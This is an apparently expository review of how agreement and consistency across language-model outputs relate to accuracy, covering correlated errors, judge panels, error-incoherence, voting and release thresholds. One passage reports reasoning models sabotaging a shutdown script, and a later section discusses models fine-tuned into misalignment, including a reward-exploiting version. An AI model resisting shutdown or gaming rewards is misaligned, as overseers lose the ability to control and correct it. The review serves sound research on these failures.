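If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. That figure rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the models come from different families and the correlation is 0.26. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 gives 6.8%, so in this example improving accuracy helps more than using a model from a different family.

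The measured effect was even smaller. Across 15 open models, probes on models from different families had a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the shared rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Suppose two models each judge "the bridge opened before 1933" and "the bridge opened in 1933 or later". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. If this happens on 6 of 100 such pairs, the rate of shared errors is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this lower bound a consistency floor. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without an answer key those cases look the same as ones in which both models are right.

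### Panels of judges

People often use language models as judges, which grade or label other outputs, and treat agreement among several judges as a sign of quality. Shared errors reduce the value of each extra judge. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Half of these mistakes had a common form, the label "contradiction" where it did not apply.

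A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A model used as a judge can also distort a ranking. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores, because the judge marked their errors as correct whenever it made the same errors. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

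In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested whether consistency can replace an answer key in finance. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exam questions and calculation problems, each in its original form and in three versions altered by changes such as shuffled options, paraphrases, translations and added text. They converted the entropy of the four answers into a score, where 1 means all four agree, and called answers highly consistent if they scored at least 0.8.

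| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Less consistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as highly consistent ones. But the highly consistent group still contained 60% of the errors, because it contained 90% of the answers. Keeping only this group would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

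The paper also stresses that 77.7% of the highly consistent errors were identical in every version. This figure adds little because a multiple-choice question needs four identical answers to score 0.8; if one of the four differs, the score falls to 0.59. The number of identical errors, 942, equals the number of highly consistent errors on the three multiple-choice tests. None of the errors on free-form calculations therefore seem to have counted as identical, perhaps because the numbers were formatted differently.

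Both models were highly consistent and wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, 3.54 times the paper's estimate of 45 for independent models. Part of this excess must come from question difficulty, because a hard question makes both models more likely to err even if they fail for unrelated reasons.

### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that more consistent models can be more open to mistakes. They use "consistency" in another sense, to mean that a model's judgment of an output fits the instruction it followed to produce that output. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve the new question. The researchers ran a set of such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

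At the same level of medical exam performance, a model with a consistency score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a clinical error that doctors had confirmed (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency did not predict which medical concepts would lead to errors (p = 0.66).

The evidence for a general dilemma is thin. The comparison covers only ten models, and the result weakened substantially when the researchers left out a test of whether a model will endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would do well on many of the consistency tests and might also fail to catch clinical errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

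### Why wrong answers repeat

Tan and colleagues suspect that common misconceptions in the training data cause models to repeat wrong answers, but they did not test this. A false statement that appears on many web pages could become the most probable answer, and models trained on similar pages would then share it. A misleading question can also lead models to the same wrong answer. On one visual puzzle in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), nine of ten models were wrong, and six of them gave the same answer, which results from ignoring the change the question introduces.

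Position habits, such as avoiding option D, can produce agreement in multiple-choice tests, but they cannot explain repeated errors in open-ended answers. They also don't explain why a model's wrong answers coincide more often with reasoning switched on, since Althoubi compared the same weights on the same options. On the open-ended mathematics problems in MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off.

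Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can narrow the range of outputs. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It averages the entropy H over the tokens of an output and raises e to that power:

BF = exp( average H per token )

Two equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 2, and a split of 95% to 5% gives 1.22. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis, includes a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions on reasoning, news and story writing. It reports that post-training concentrates probability sharply in the early part of an output, and that written reasoning extends the effect to later parts.

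Narrowing can make an unstable error stable, although it does not by itself favour wrong answers. In the earlier canal example, the wrong year had a probability of 0.45 and the right year 0.35. Sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.1 raises the wrong year to 0.92 and lowers the right year to 0.07. For the tunnel, where the right year had 0.45, the same sharpening raises the right year to 0.92. It makes the answers to both questions look settled when they had looked uncertain. Post-training is more complicated than a change of temperature, and Ding mentions it only as a possible reason for GPT-4.1's high agreement. Training that rewards agreement directly could have a similar effect.

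### Newer models

Tests from late 2026 still find repeated and shared errors, but most of these tests are small or compare different models instead of repeating one model many times. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 99 trivia questions, then drew three more answers to each. Sonnet got eight questions wrong and repeated its mistake in all three extra answers on two of them. DeepSeek did so on four of its nine errors. With so few errors, the true shares could be anywhere from 3% to 65% for Sonnet and from 14% to 79% for DeepSeek. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between answers did, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement.

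Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand. Automatic marking had counted 14 errors for DeepSeek, but four of those answers were right and one question was in dispute. These checks are especially important here because a right answer that the key marks as wrong will usually repeat in every run and so look like a self-consistent error.

The largest recent test is in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which studied cases where an agent read all the facts of a situation correctly and then chose the wrong action. All 14 competent fast systems failed this way on the same 141 situations; by chance, they would be expected to share none. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it acts, chose correctly in 88% of all situations but in only 40% of those 141.

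## When answers differ without being wrong

Disagreement among a model's answers is only weak evidence of error, and the same is true of agreement as evidence of correctness. Suppose someone asks a model ten times for an animal that lives in the desert, and gets "camel" in five runs and "scorpion" in the other five. Every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. If the model were asked about the bridge ten times and gave the same wrong year nine times and the right year once, the entropy would be only 0.33 nats.

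### Four reasons for different answers

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | "Name an animal that lives in the desert." | Check each answer separately |
| Ambiguous question | "How long is the bridge?", which could mean the main span or the whole structure | Clarify the question and ask again |
| Indifference | "Heads or tails?" | Allow a neutral answer and swap the options |
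| Real contradiction | "It opened in 1932." and "It opened in 1934." | Rule out the other three causes |

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how the first two causes affect uncertainty scores, using 539 questions in three versions each. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the model should ask what the user means, and any other response counts as bad.

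The study tested 16 scores on five models. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score picks out bad answers no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them perfectly.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
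| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse in both of the harder settings, but for opposite reasons. Questions with several right answers raised the measured uncertainty because the model spreads its probability over all the right answers. Ambiguous questions lowered it, probably because a model can settle on one reading and repeat it, so a small spread doesn't prove that a question is clear.

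Semantic entropy also rises when valid answers differ only in precision. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tests for ambiguity by sampling ten answers, clarifying the question and sampling ten more. If the second set varies much less than the first, the question was probably ambiguous to the model. The clarification should state only the intended reading, since extra facts could also help the model find the answer.

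Ambiguous instructions can make a model look as if it has a goal of its own. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues describe such a case in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. Schlatter and colleagues told reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that this behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

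### Indifference and real contradictions

A model with no preference between two options must still pick one if the prompt allows no other answer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) forced models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and inferred preferences from the choices. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) added a neutral option in *Randomness, Not Representation*, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between countries. This result does not prove indifference, since training may discourage a model from ranking lives, but it makes the forced choices poor evidence of a firm preference.

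Models often give neutral answers when they are allowed to. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their preferences, and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. The two answers mean different things, since "depends" suggests that the question leaves out something important.

Indifference can also produce perfect agreement. *Utility Engineering* reports that many models, when indifferent between two options, choose "A" every time, regardless of which option is listed first. Ten runs with one order would then show an agreement rate of 1 even though the model has no preference. Running both orders gives an even split, and treating these cases that way helped predict the models' other choices.

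Other inconsistencies cannot come from random variation around a single ranking. In an example from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. A single ranking would then put the athlete ahead of the old woman, but when the choice was between those two, the model strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

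### Error-incoherence

One way to exclude harmless variety is to study only errors. Hägele and colleagues do this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is due to variance, which was 0.39 in the bridge example. They wanted to know whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by acting unpredictably, which would appear as variance. For a set of questions q, they add up the variance and the error before dividing:

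error-incoherence = Σ_q variance(q) / Σ_q error(q)

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, safety questions such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software and unit tests check the result. On GPQA and MMLU, the samples for each question used ten different sets of worked examples, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt.

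Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the samples for each question at the median length. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern could be a property of the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one.

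Unlike reasoning that happened to run long, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers also reduced it, because averaging cuts variance and leaves bias unchanged.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. It also rose on the hardest questions in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. Error-incoherence rose more clearly with size in networks of at most five million parameters, which the researchers trained to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

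### Why accurate models score high

Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence tends to rise with accuracy. They argue this for the main version of the measure, in which the error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. When a run returns only a letter, the calculation gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and every other letter about 10^(−12). The error is then almost zero for a right answer and L = −ln 10^(−12), or 27.6, for a wrong one.

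Let p_g be the share of runs that give the right answer and p_m the share that give the most common answer. The approximate formulas are

error ≈ (1 − p_g) L

bias part ≈ (p_m − p_g) L

variance ≈ (1 − p_m) L

The bias part is the error of a central answer, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities from all the runs, rescaled to add up to 1. Because the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1, this mean puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer, even if that answer is only slightly more common than the next. If the most common answer is right, the bias part is about zero and nearly all the error counts as variance.

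Graham and colleagues ran the original code on four invented sets of nine runs:

| Answers in nine runs | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| 8 right, 1 wrong | 1.000 |
| 1 right, 8 with the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| 4 right, 3 with one wrong answer, 2 with another | 0.997 |
| 3 right, 3 with each of two wrong answers | 0.940 |

In each of the first two rows, one run in nine differs from the usual answer, so the variance is 27.6/9, or 3.1. The total error is also 3.1 in the first row but 24.6 in the second, so the scores are 1 and 1/8.

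The squared-error version has a milder form of the same problem. If a model's answers across runs are split between the right one and a single wrong one, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy, so the first two rows would score 0.89 and 0.11. The error-incoherence of a single SWE-bench unit test likewise equals its pass rate. For example, a test that passes in 90% of runs has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance.

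### Pooling over questions

Adding up the sums before dividing reduces the influence of questions that the model usually gets right, because they contribute little error. Pooling the first two rows of the table gives 2/9, or 0.22, while the average of their scores is 0.56. With the approximate formulas, L cancels out and the pooled score is

Σ (1 − p_m) / Σ (1 − p_g)

This is the number of runs that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of runs that are wrong. An error that the model repeats in every run adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. A better model makes fewer such errors, so its score can rise even if its answers vary less. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

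| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer in every run | 40 | 5 |
| Questions with a right majority | 60 | 95 |
| Share of right runs on those questions | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that depart from the usual answer | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Wrong runs | 52.0% | 14.5% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.66 |

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data: the entropy of the answers, the chance that two runs disagree, the share of runs that depart from the usual answer, and the error rate on questions the model usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The four other measures were all lower for the largest model in those families and in Llama 3, and they also fell on GPQA.

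The alternative measures also depend on accuracy, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. They show that the larger models varied less overall, but not whether the remaining errors were more or less consistent.

### The case for error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues state that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. By that standard, the stronger model in the example deserves its higher score because a larger share of its remaining errors varies from run to run.

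Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, made a similar argument in reply to an earlier critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). Its example was a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would have an error-incoherence of about 0.999 despite its tiny error. The critique questioned why that high score should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same across runs or over time.

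Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it to say that the measure concerns incoherence in errors. A co-author agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein called the link between incoherence and task length "extremely robust" and the link with intelligence complex.

Total error rose with reasoning length, so the share due to variance could rise only if variance rose even faster. The rise in that share is therefore good evidence that answers varied more where models reasoned for longer, whatever the cause. Total error falls as models grow, however, so the share can rise even while variance falls, and a rising share is not evidence that larger models contradict themselves more.

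A comment under the critique also pointed out that variance is not always a fault, since the best strategy in some games is to choose at random and users of a creative writing tool want variety. Hägele and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using tasks with a defined target, but they then cannot apply the measure to questions without one.

### Counting incompatible positions

Graham and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a right answer. They call two responses incompatible if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. Their 175 questions are short and clear to exclude ambiguity. Each has either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, to make indifference unlikely. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, and another is whether someone who finds a wallet may keep the cash and post the wallet back. Others concern the model's identity,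 its tools and its attitude to human control.

Each model answers each question 20 times. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorts the 20 responses into groups of compatible positions, and the score is the entropy of the groups. The model may answer in any form, so a refusal or a statement that the question is unclear counts as one position if every run gives it.

The 16 ordinary models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average entropy of about 0.06 nats. When one response in 20 differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.20 nats, so a model would reach this average if that happened on 30% of the questions and all 20 responses agreed on the others. Depending on the model, all 20 responses took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

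The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow kind of example. Safety researchers use such models to study how misaligned behaviour arises. The fine-tuned models' average entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than the original's. A version trained to write insecure code scored 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original took the same position every time.

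Another version, trained on facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler. But it was equally likely to identify the user as Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?", so it had not simply adopted a stable persona.

Lost ability may explain some of the incoherence. The insecure-code version scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics, and a version trained to exploit scoring rules scored 20 points lower. The Hitler version lost no accuracy on that test but was still incoherent. Adding reasoning to the training examples lowered the entropy of these three versions by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, but they remained less coherent than the ordinary models. Mixing in an equal amount of harmless data returned two other versions, trained on politically slanted economics answers, to the original level.

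In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 mostly factual questions in three framings, such as neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. With 20 responses to each framing, they split the total entropy in two:

H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

G is the group a response falls into and V is the framing. H(G | V) is the average entropy within a framing, and I(G; V) is the entropy added by differences between framings. If every response were "yes" under one framing and "no" under the other two, the total entropy would be 0.64 nats, all of it due to framing. The total for the ordinary models was below 0.08 nats. Where the total was appreciable, most of it came from variation within a framing.

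### Checks on the judge

Graham and colleagues checked the judge in four ways:

- **Repeats in shuffled order.** The judge sorted every set of responses three times. The groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.90, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.
- **A second judge.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, reached an index of 0.85 with the main judge. The two agreed on whether a set held one position or several in 92% of cases.
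- **Invented responses.** On 87 sets with known groups, including some with one dissenter in 20, the main judge made no mistakes.
- **Embeddings.** When the judge split a set, a method based on embeddings also split it 95% of the time.

The first two checks show that the groupings are repeatable, but both judges are Claude models with the same instructions, so they may share errors. The invented sets had clear answers, so they provide less evidence about borderline cases. The embedding method made 6.3 groups per set on average, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would probably have split most sets anyway. None of the checks compared the judge's groupings with groupings made by people.

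Grouping responses by compatibility can also produce more than one valid result. Suppose four responses say that a bridge opened in 1932, one says 1934 and five say "the early 1930s". The vague responses are compatible with either year. Grouping them with the 1932 responses gives an entropy of 0.33 nats, while grouping them with the 1934 response gives 0.67.

### The cost of avoiding false alarms

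The measure is designed to have high specificity, meaning that it rarely flags harmless variation. The judge is told that finding no contradiction is common and that every split needs a concrete justification. A high score is therefore a serious warning, but the measure can miss subtle contradictions. The low scores of ordinary models don't prove that its specificity is high, because a measure that missed most contradictions would give low scores too.

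The choice of questions also favours ordinary models. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut answer largely matches what developers train models to say. The questions leave out difficult technical problems, on which the same models can be much less stable. GPT-4.1, one of the 16 ordinary models, had an average agreement rate of only 0.89 on the science questions in Ding's audit. Graham and colleagues also did not test separately whether each question was free of ambiguity and indifference, which they could have done, for example, by clarifying the questions and resampling.

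Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions. Even if all 20 responses to a question take the same position, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of contradicting responses is 14%.

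## Using a stability score to select, accept or withhold an output

People usually compute a stability score so they can act on it. The table lists five common uses and the main way each one fails.

| Use | Procedure | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among candidates | Return the most common answer | The most common answer is wrong |
| Accept or withhold an answer | Accept only above an agreement threshold | Repeated errors pass |
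| Buy more runs | Sample until one answer has a clear lead | Near-ties use up the budget, and the leader may still be wrong |
| Refer a case | Send cases with low agreement to a person or another model | Confident errors never reach the person, and the other model may be no better |
| Block a release | Reject a new version that deviates too often | A consistently wrong version passes, or a good one fails by chance |

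### Choosing among candidates

A majority vote counts every run equally. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted vote called CISC. The model writes several answers with their reasoning, then rates each one to produce a confidence score c_i. The softmax formula that turns token scores into probabilities also turns these confidence scores into weights, with a setting T in place of the temperature. CISC selects the answer with the largest total weight.

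A lower T gives confidence more weight relative to frequency. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.6 to each of the six bridge answers that say 1932, 0.9 to each of the three that say 1934, and 0.5 to the one that says 1930. At T = 0.5, 1932 still wins, with 0.49 of the weight against 0.44 for 1934. At T = 0.2, 1934 wins by 0.67 to 0.30. If the model were more confident in 1932 than in 1934, the weighting would increase the wrong answer's lead.

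The researchers tested four kinds of confidence score on nine open models and four sets of reasoning problems. The third column below shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Plain votes matched by ten weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
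| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Probability of rating the answer 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

When scores were used to weight votes, the best-calibrated score helped least. A score that gives 0.95 to every answer on easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives all the votes on a question the same weight, so it can't help choose between answers. Even the best score ranked the right answer higher only 62.3% of the time, so weighting mainly reduces the number of runs needed. With ten runs each, it raised accuracy by only about 1% over a plain vote.

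Free-form answers, such as summaries, rarely match exactly, so counting identical answers rarely identifies a majority. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) puts all the candidates in one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. If the answer is a list of names, for example, the model can pick the list whose names appear most often in the other candidates. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) argues that the extra prompt is slow and that the model may be a biased judge, so it compares the candidates through learned embeddings instead. Both methods look for consensus, so neither helps when most candidates share an error.

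### Deciding how many more runs to buy

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give guarantees for majority voting. If there are k possible answers and the most probable one leads the next by δ, then after n independent runs

P(vote differs from the most probable answer) ≤ (k − 1) exp(−nδ² / 2)

If the true shares for the bridge are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then δ is 0.3, and 82 runs bring this limit below 5%. The guarantee would hold, but the vote would almost certainly return 1932, the wrong year. The paper sometimes calls the vote "correct", meaning only that it matches the model's most probable answer.

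In practice nobody knows δ in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also propose a stopping rule that works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each run that the current leader will come up again. In a simplified version, the stake grows by a factor of 1.6 if it does and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 if the runner-up appears. If the two answers were equally likely, the stake would not grow on average, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. Seven wins in a row take it to 26.8. A second series of bets sets the leader against all the answers outside the top two, and sampling stops when both stakes reach 20. For an error limit ε, the number of runs is roughly

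N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two answers. With ε = 0.05, this gives about 9 runs for a split of 0.9 to 0.1, 60 for the bridge and 479 for the canal question, where the wrong year leads by 0.45 to 0.35. The rule therefore spends most on near-ties.

The savings in the paper's tests are modest. On MATH-500 with ε = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 74.9 runs when the limit was 100, and 9.7 when the limit was 10. Accuracy was unchanged in both cases, at about 62%.

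*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* concludes that certified stopping saves nothing at ordinary budgets, because its own rule needs at least 53 runs, even if they all agree. Other rules can stop sooner. In one test in *CITE* (2026), the betting rule certified an answer within 64 runs in 67% of trials, after an average of 16 runs. *CITE* proposes a different rule for an answer chosen in advance, and its abstract calls the result "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness".

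Some rules certify more than that one answer is ahead. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) requires the answer to have more than half of the probability, a condition no answer to the tunnel or canal question could meet. It uses a second model's ratings to place the bets, and poor ratings delay the result but don't make it invalid. *CGES* stops when one answer's estimated probability of being right passes a threshold, so it depends on good confidence scores. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Feng, Alonso and colleagues, varies the number of samples from question to question.

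The guarantees for voting assume independent runs. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that correlation between runs makes it unclear which claim such a test controls.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Suppose a team has labelled 200 cases, and the majority answer is wrong in 54 of them. Agreement is at least 0.8 in 120 cases, and 18 of those answers are wrong. Accepting only these 120 answers gives 60% coverage and a 15% error rate, compared with a 27% error rate if the team accepts every answer. Stricter cut-offs give other points on the risk-coverage curve.

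| Lowest agreement accepted | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 54 | 100% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 18 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 8 | 40% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 4 | 25% | 8% |

Raising the agreement cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 withholds 10 more wrong answers and 30 more right ones. Raising it again to 1.0 withholds another 4 wrong answers and 26 right ones. The four remaining wrong answers are unanimous, so no agreement cut-off can remove them. The error rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 9% to 23% at a cut-off of 0.8 and 2% to 19% at 1.0.

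After choosing a cut-off, the team should check it on fresh cases. A team that wants to keep searching can instead use Li and Long's upper limit on the error rate. The limit holds for every rule under comparison and every sample size at once, so the team can try many rules and stop at any point.

All these figures depend on the mix of questions. Suppose 150 of the 200 cases were routine and 50 were hard. At a cut-off of 0.8, the system accepted 100 routine answers, of which 8 were wrong, and 20 hard ones, of which 10 were wrong. If the next 200 cases are 75 routine and 125 hard, and nothing else changes, the system will accept 50 routine answers with 4 errors and 50 hard ones with 25 errors. The error rate among accepted answers nearly doubles, from 15% to 29%, but coverage falls only from 60% to 50%, so a team that watches only coverage could easily miss the problem.

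If the team knows the new mix, it can reweight its old labels. Each case gets a weight equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share. Here the weights are 0.5 for routine cases and 2.5 for hard ones. The 18 errors then count as 8 × 0.5 + 10 × 2.5 = 29, which matches the forecast. This works only if the error rate within each type stays the same. Labelling a random sample of accepted answers every week would also reveal other changes.

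A system can return several answers instead of withholding one. For each labelled case, the team lists the answers by frequency and records the rank of the first acceptable one. To include an acceptable answer 90% of the time, it takes the 181st smallest of the 200 ranks, because 0.9 × 201 rounds up to 181. If an acceptable answer came first in 146 cases, second in 30 and third in 8, the 181st rank is 3, so the system should return its top three answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* uses this method and adds a flag when the right answer may not be among the candidates. The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, so it no longer holds if the mix of questions changes. With a rank of 3, the method also flags every case whose samples all agree, because there is only one candidate.

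### Costs, referrals and releases

The right cut-off depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a person can check an answer for $6 and will find any error, while accepting a wrong answer costs $50. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 6/50, or 12%.

Answers accepted at a cut-off of 0.9 have an average error rate of 10%, but the rate is 8% for unanimous answers and 13% for the 30 others, so the team should send those 30 to the person. Accepting only unanimous answers costs $1,100 in total, compared with $1,120 for a cut-off of 0.9, $1,380 for 0.8 and $1,200 for checking everything. If a wrong answer cost $500, checking everything would be cheapest.

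With a cut-off of 0.8, the person would see 36 of the 54 errors and miss the other 18. Referring the uncertain cases to a larger model would leave the same 18 errors unchecked, and it helps only if that model is more accurate on the uncertain cases, which it wasn't in Ding's simulation.

A release test needs a separate tolerance for each kind of deviation. With no deviations in the test runs, the formula for the 95% upper bound gives the number of runs required:

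| Deviation | Highest rate allowed | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording, same year | 20% | 14 |
| Different year | 5% | 59 |
| Refund without an identity check | 0.1% | 2,995 |

A rule that blocks a release after a single deviation also blocks some good versions. A version that skips the identity check once in 10,000 runs does so at a tenth of the allowed rate, but it would still fail the third test 26% of the time. Allowing a few deviations in a larger number of runs reduces such failures.

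The release test also needs labelled cases, since a version that always gives 1932 would pass the test in the second row. In the example of 200 cases, the majority answer is right in 73%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is 67%. A team that requires at least 70% should therefore not approve the release yet.

### Twenty answers to a radiology question

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes medical answers safer. The test used 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm or delay. Eight models answered once at temperature zero and then by a vote over 20 samples. The votes for two DeepSeek models used only five and three samples.

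| | One answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, question alone | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| High-risk errors, question alone | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy, with retrieved passages | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| High-risk errors, with retrieved passages | 7.4% | 6.9% |

A gain of 0.7 percentage points is between one and two questions per model, so voting made little difference.

The study also measured dangerous overconfidence, meaning a wrong and clinically risky answer with a stability score of at least 0.80, where 1 means that all samples agree. When the prompt contained only the question, this happened on 6.9% of questions. About three quarters of the high-risk errors would have passed a threshold of 0.80. Because the measure needs repeated samples, the results cannot show whether voting made dangerous overconfidence more or less common.

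High-risk errors also clustered on a few questions. In a larger test with 34 models, more than half of the models made such an error on each of 15 questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option, so voting among models would not have helped on that question.

### Agreement as a training reward

Some researchers use agreement to train models as well as to judge them. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model without giving it the right answers. The model answers a question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards outputs that match it.

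Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 after the model was trained on the same questions without their answers. Its score on GPQA fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

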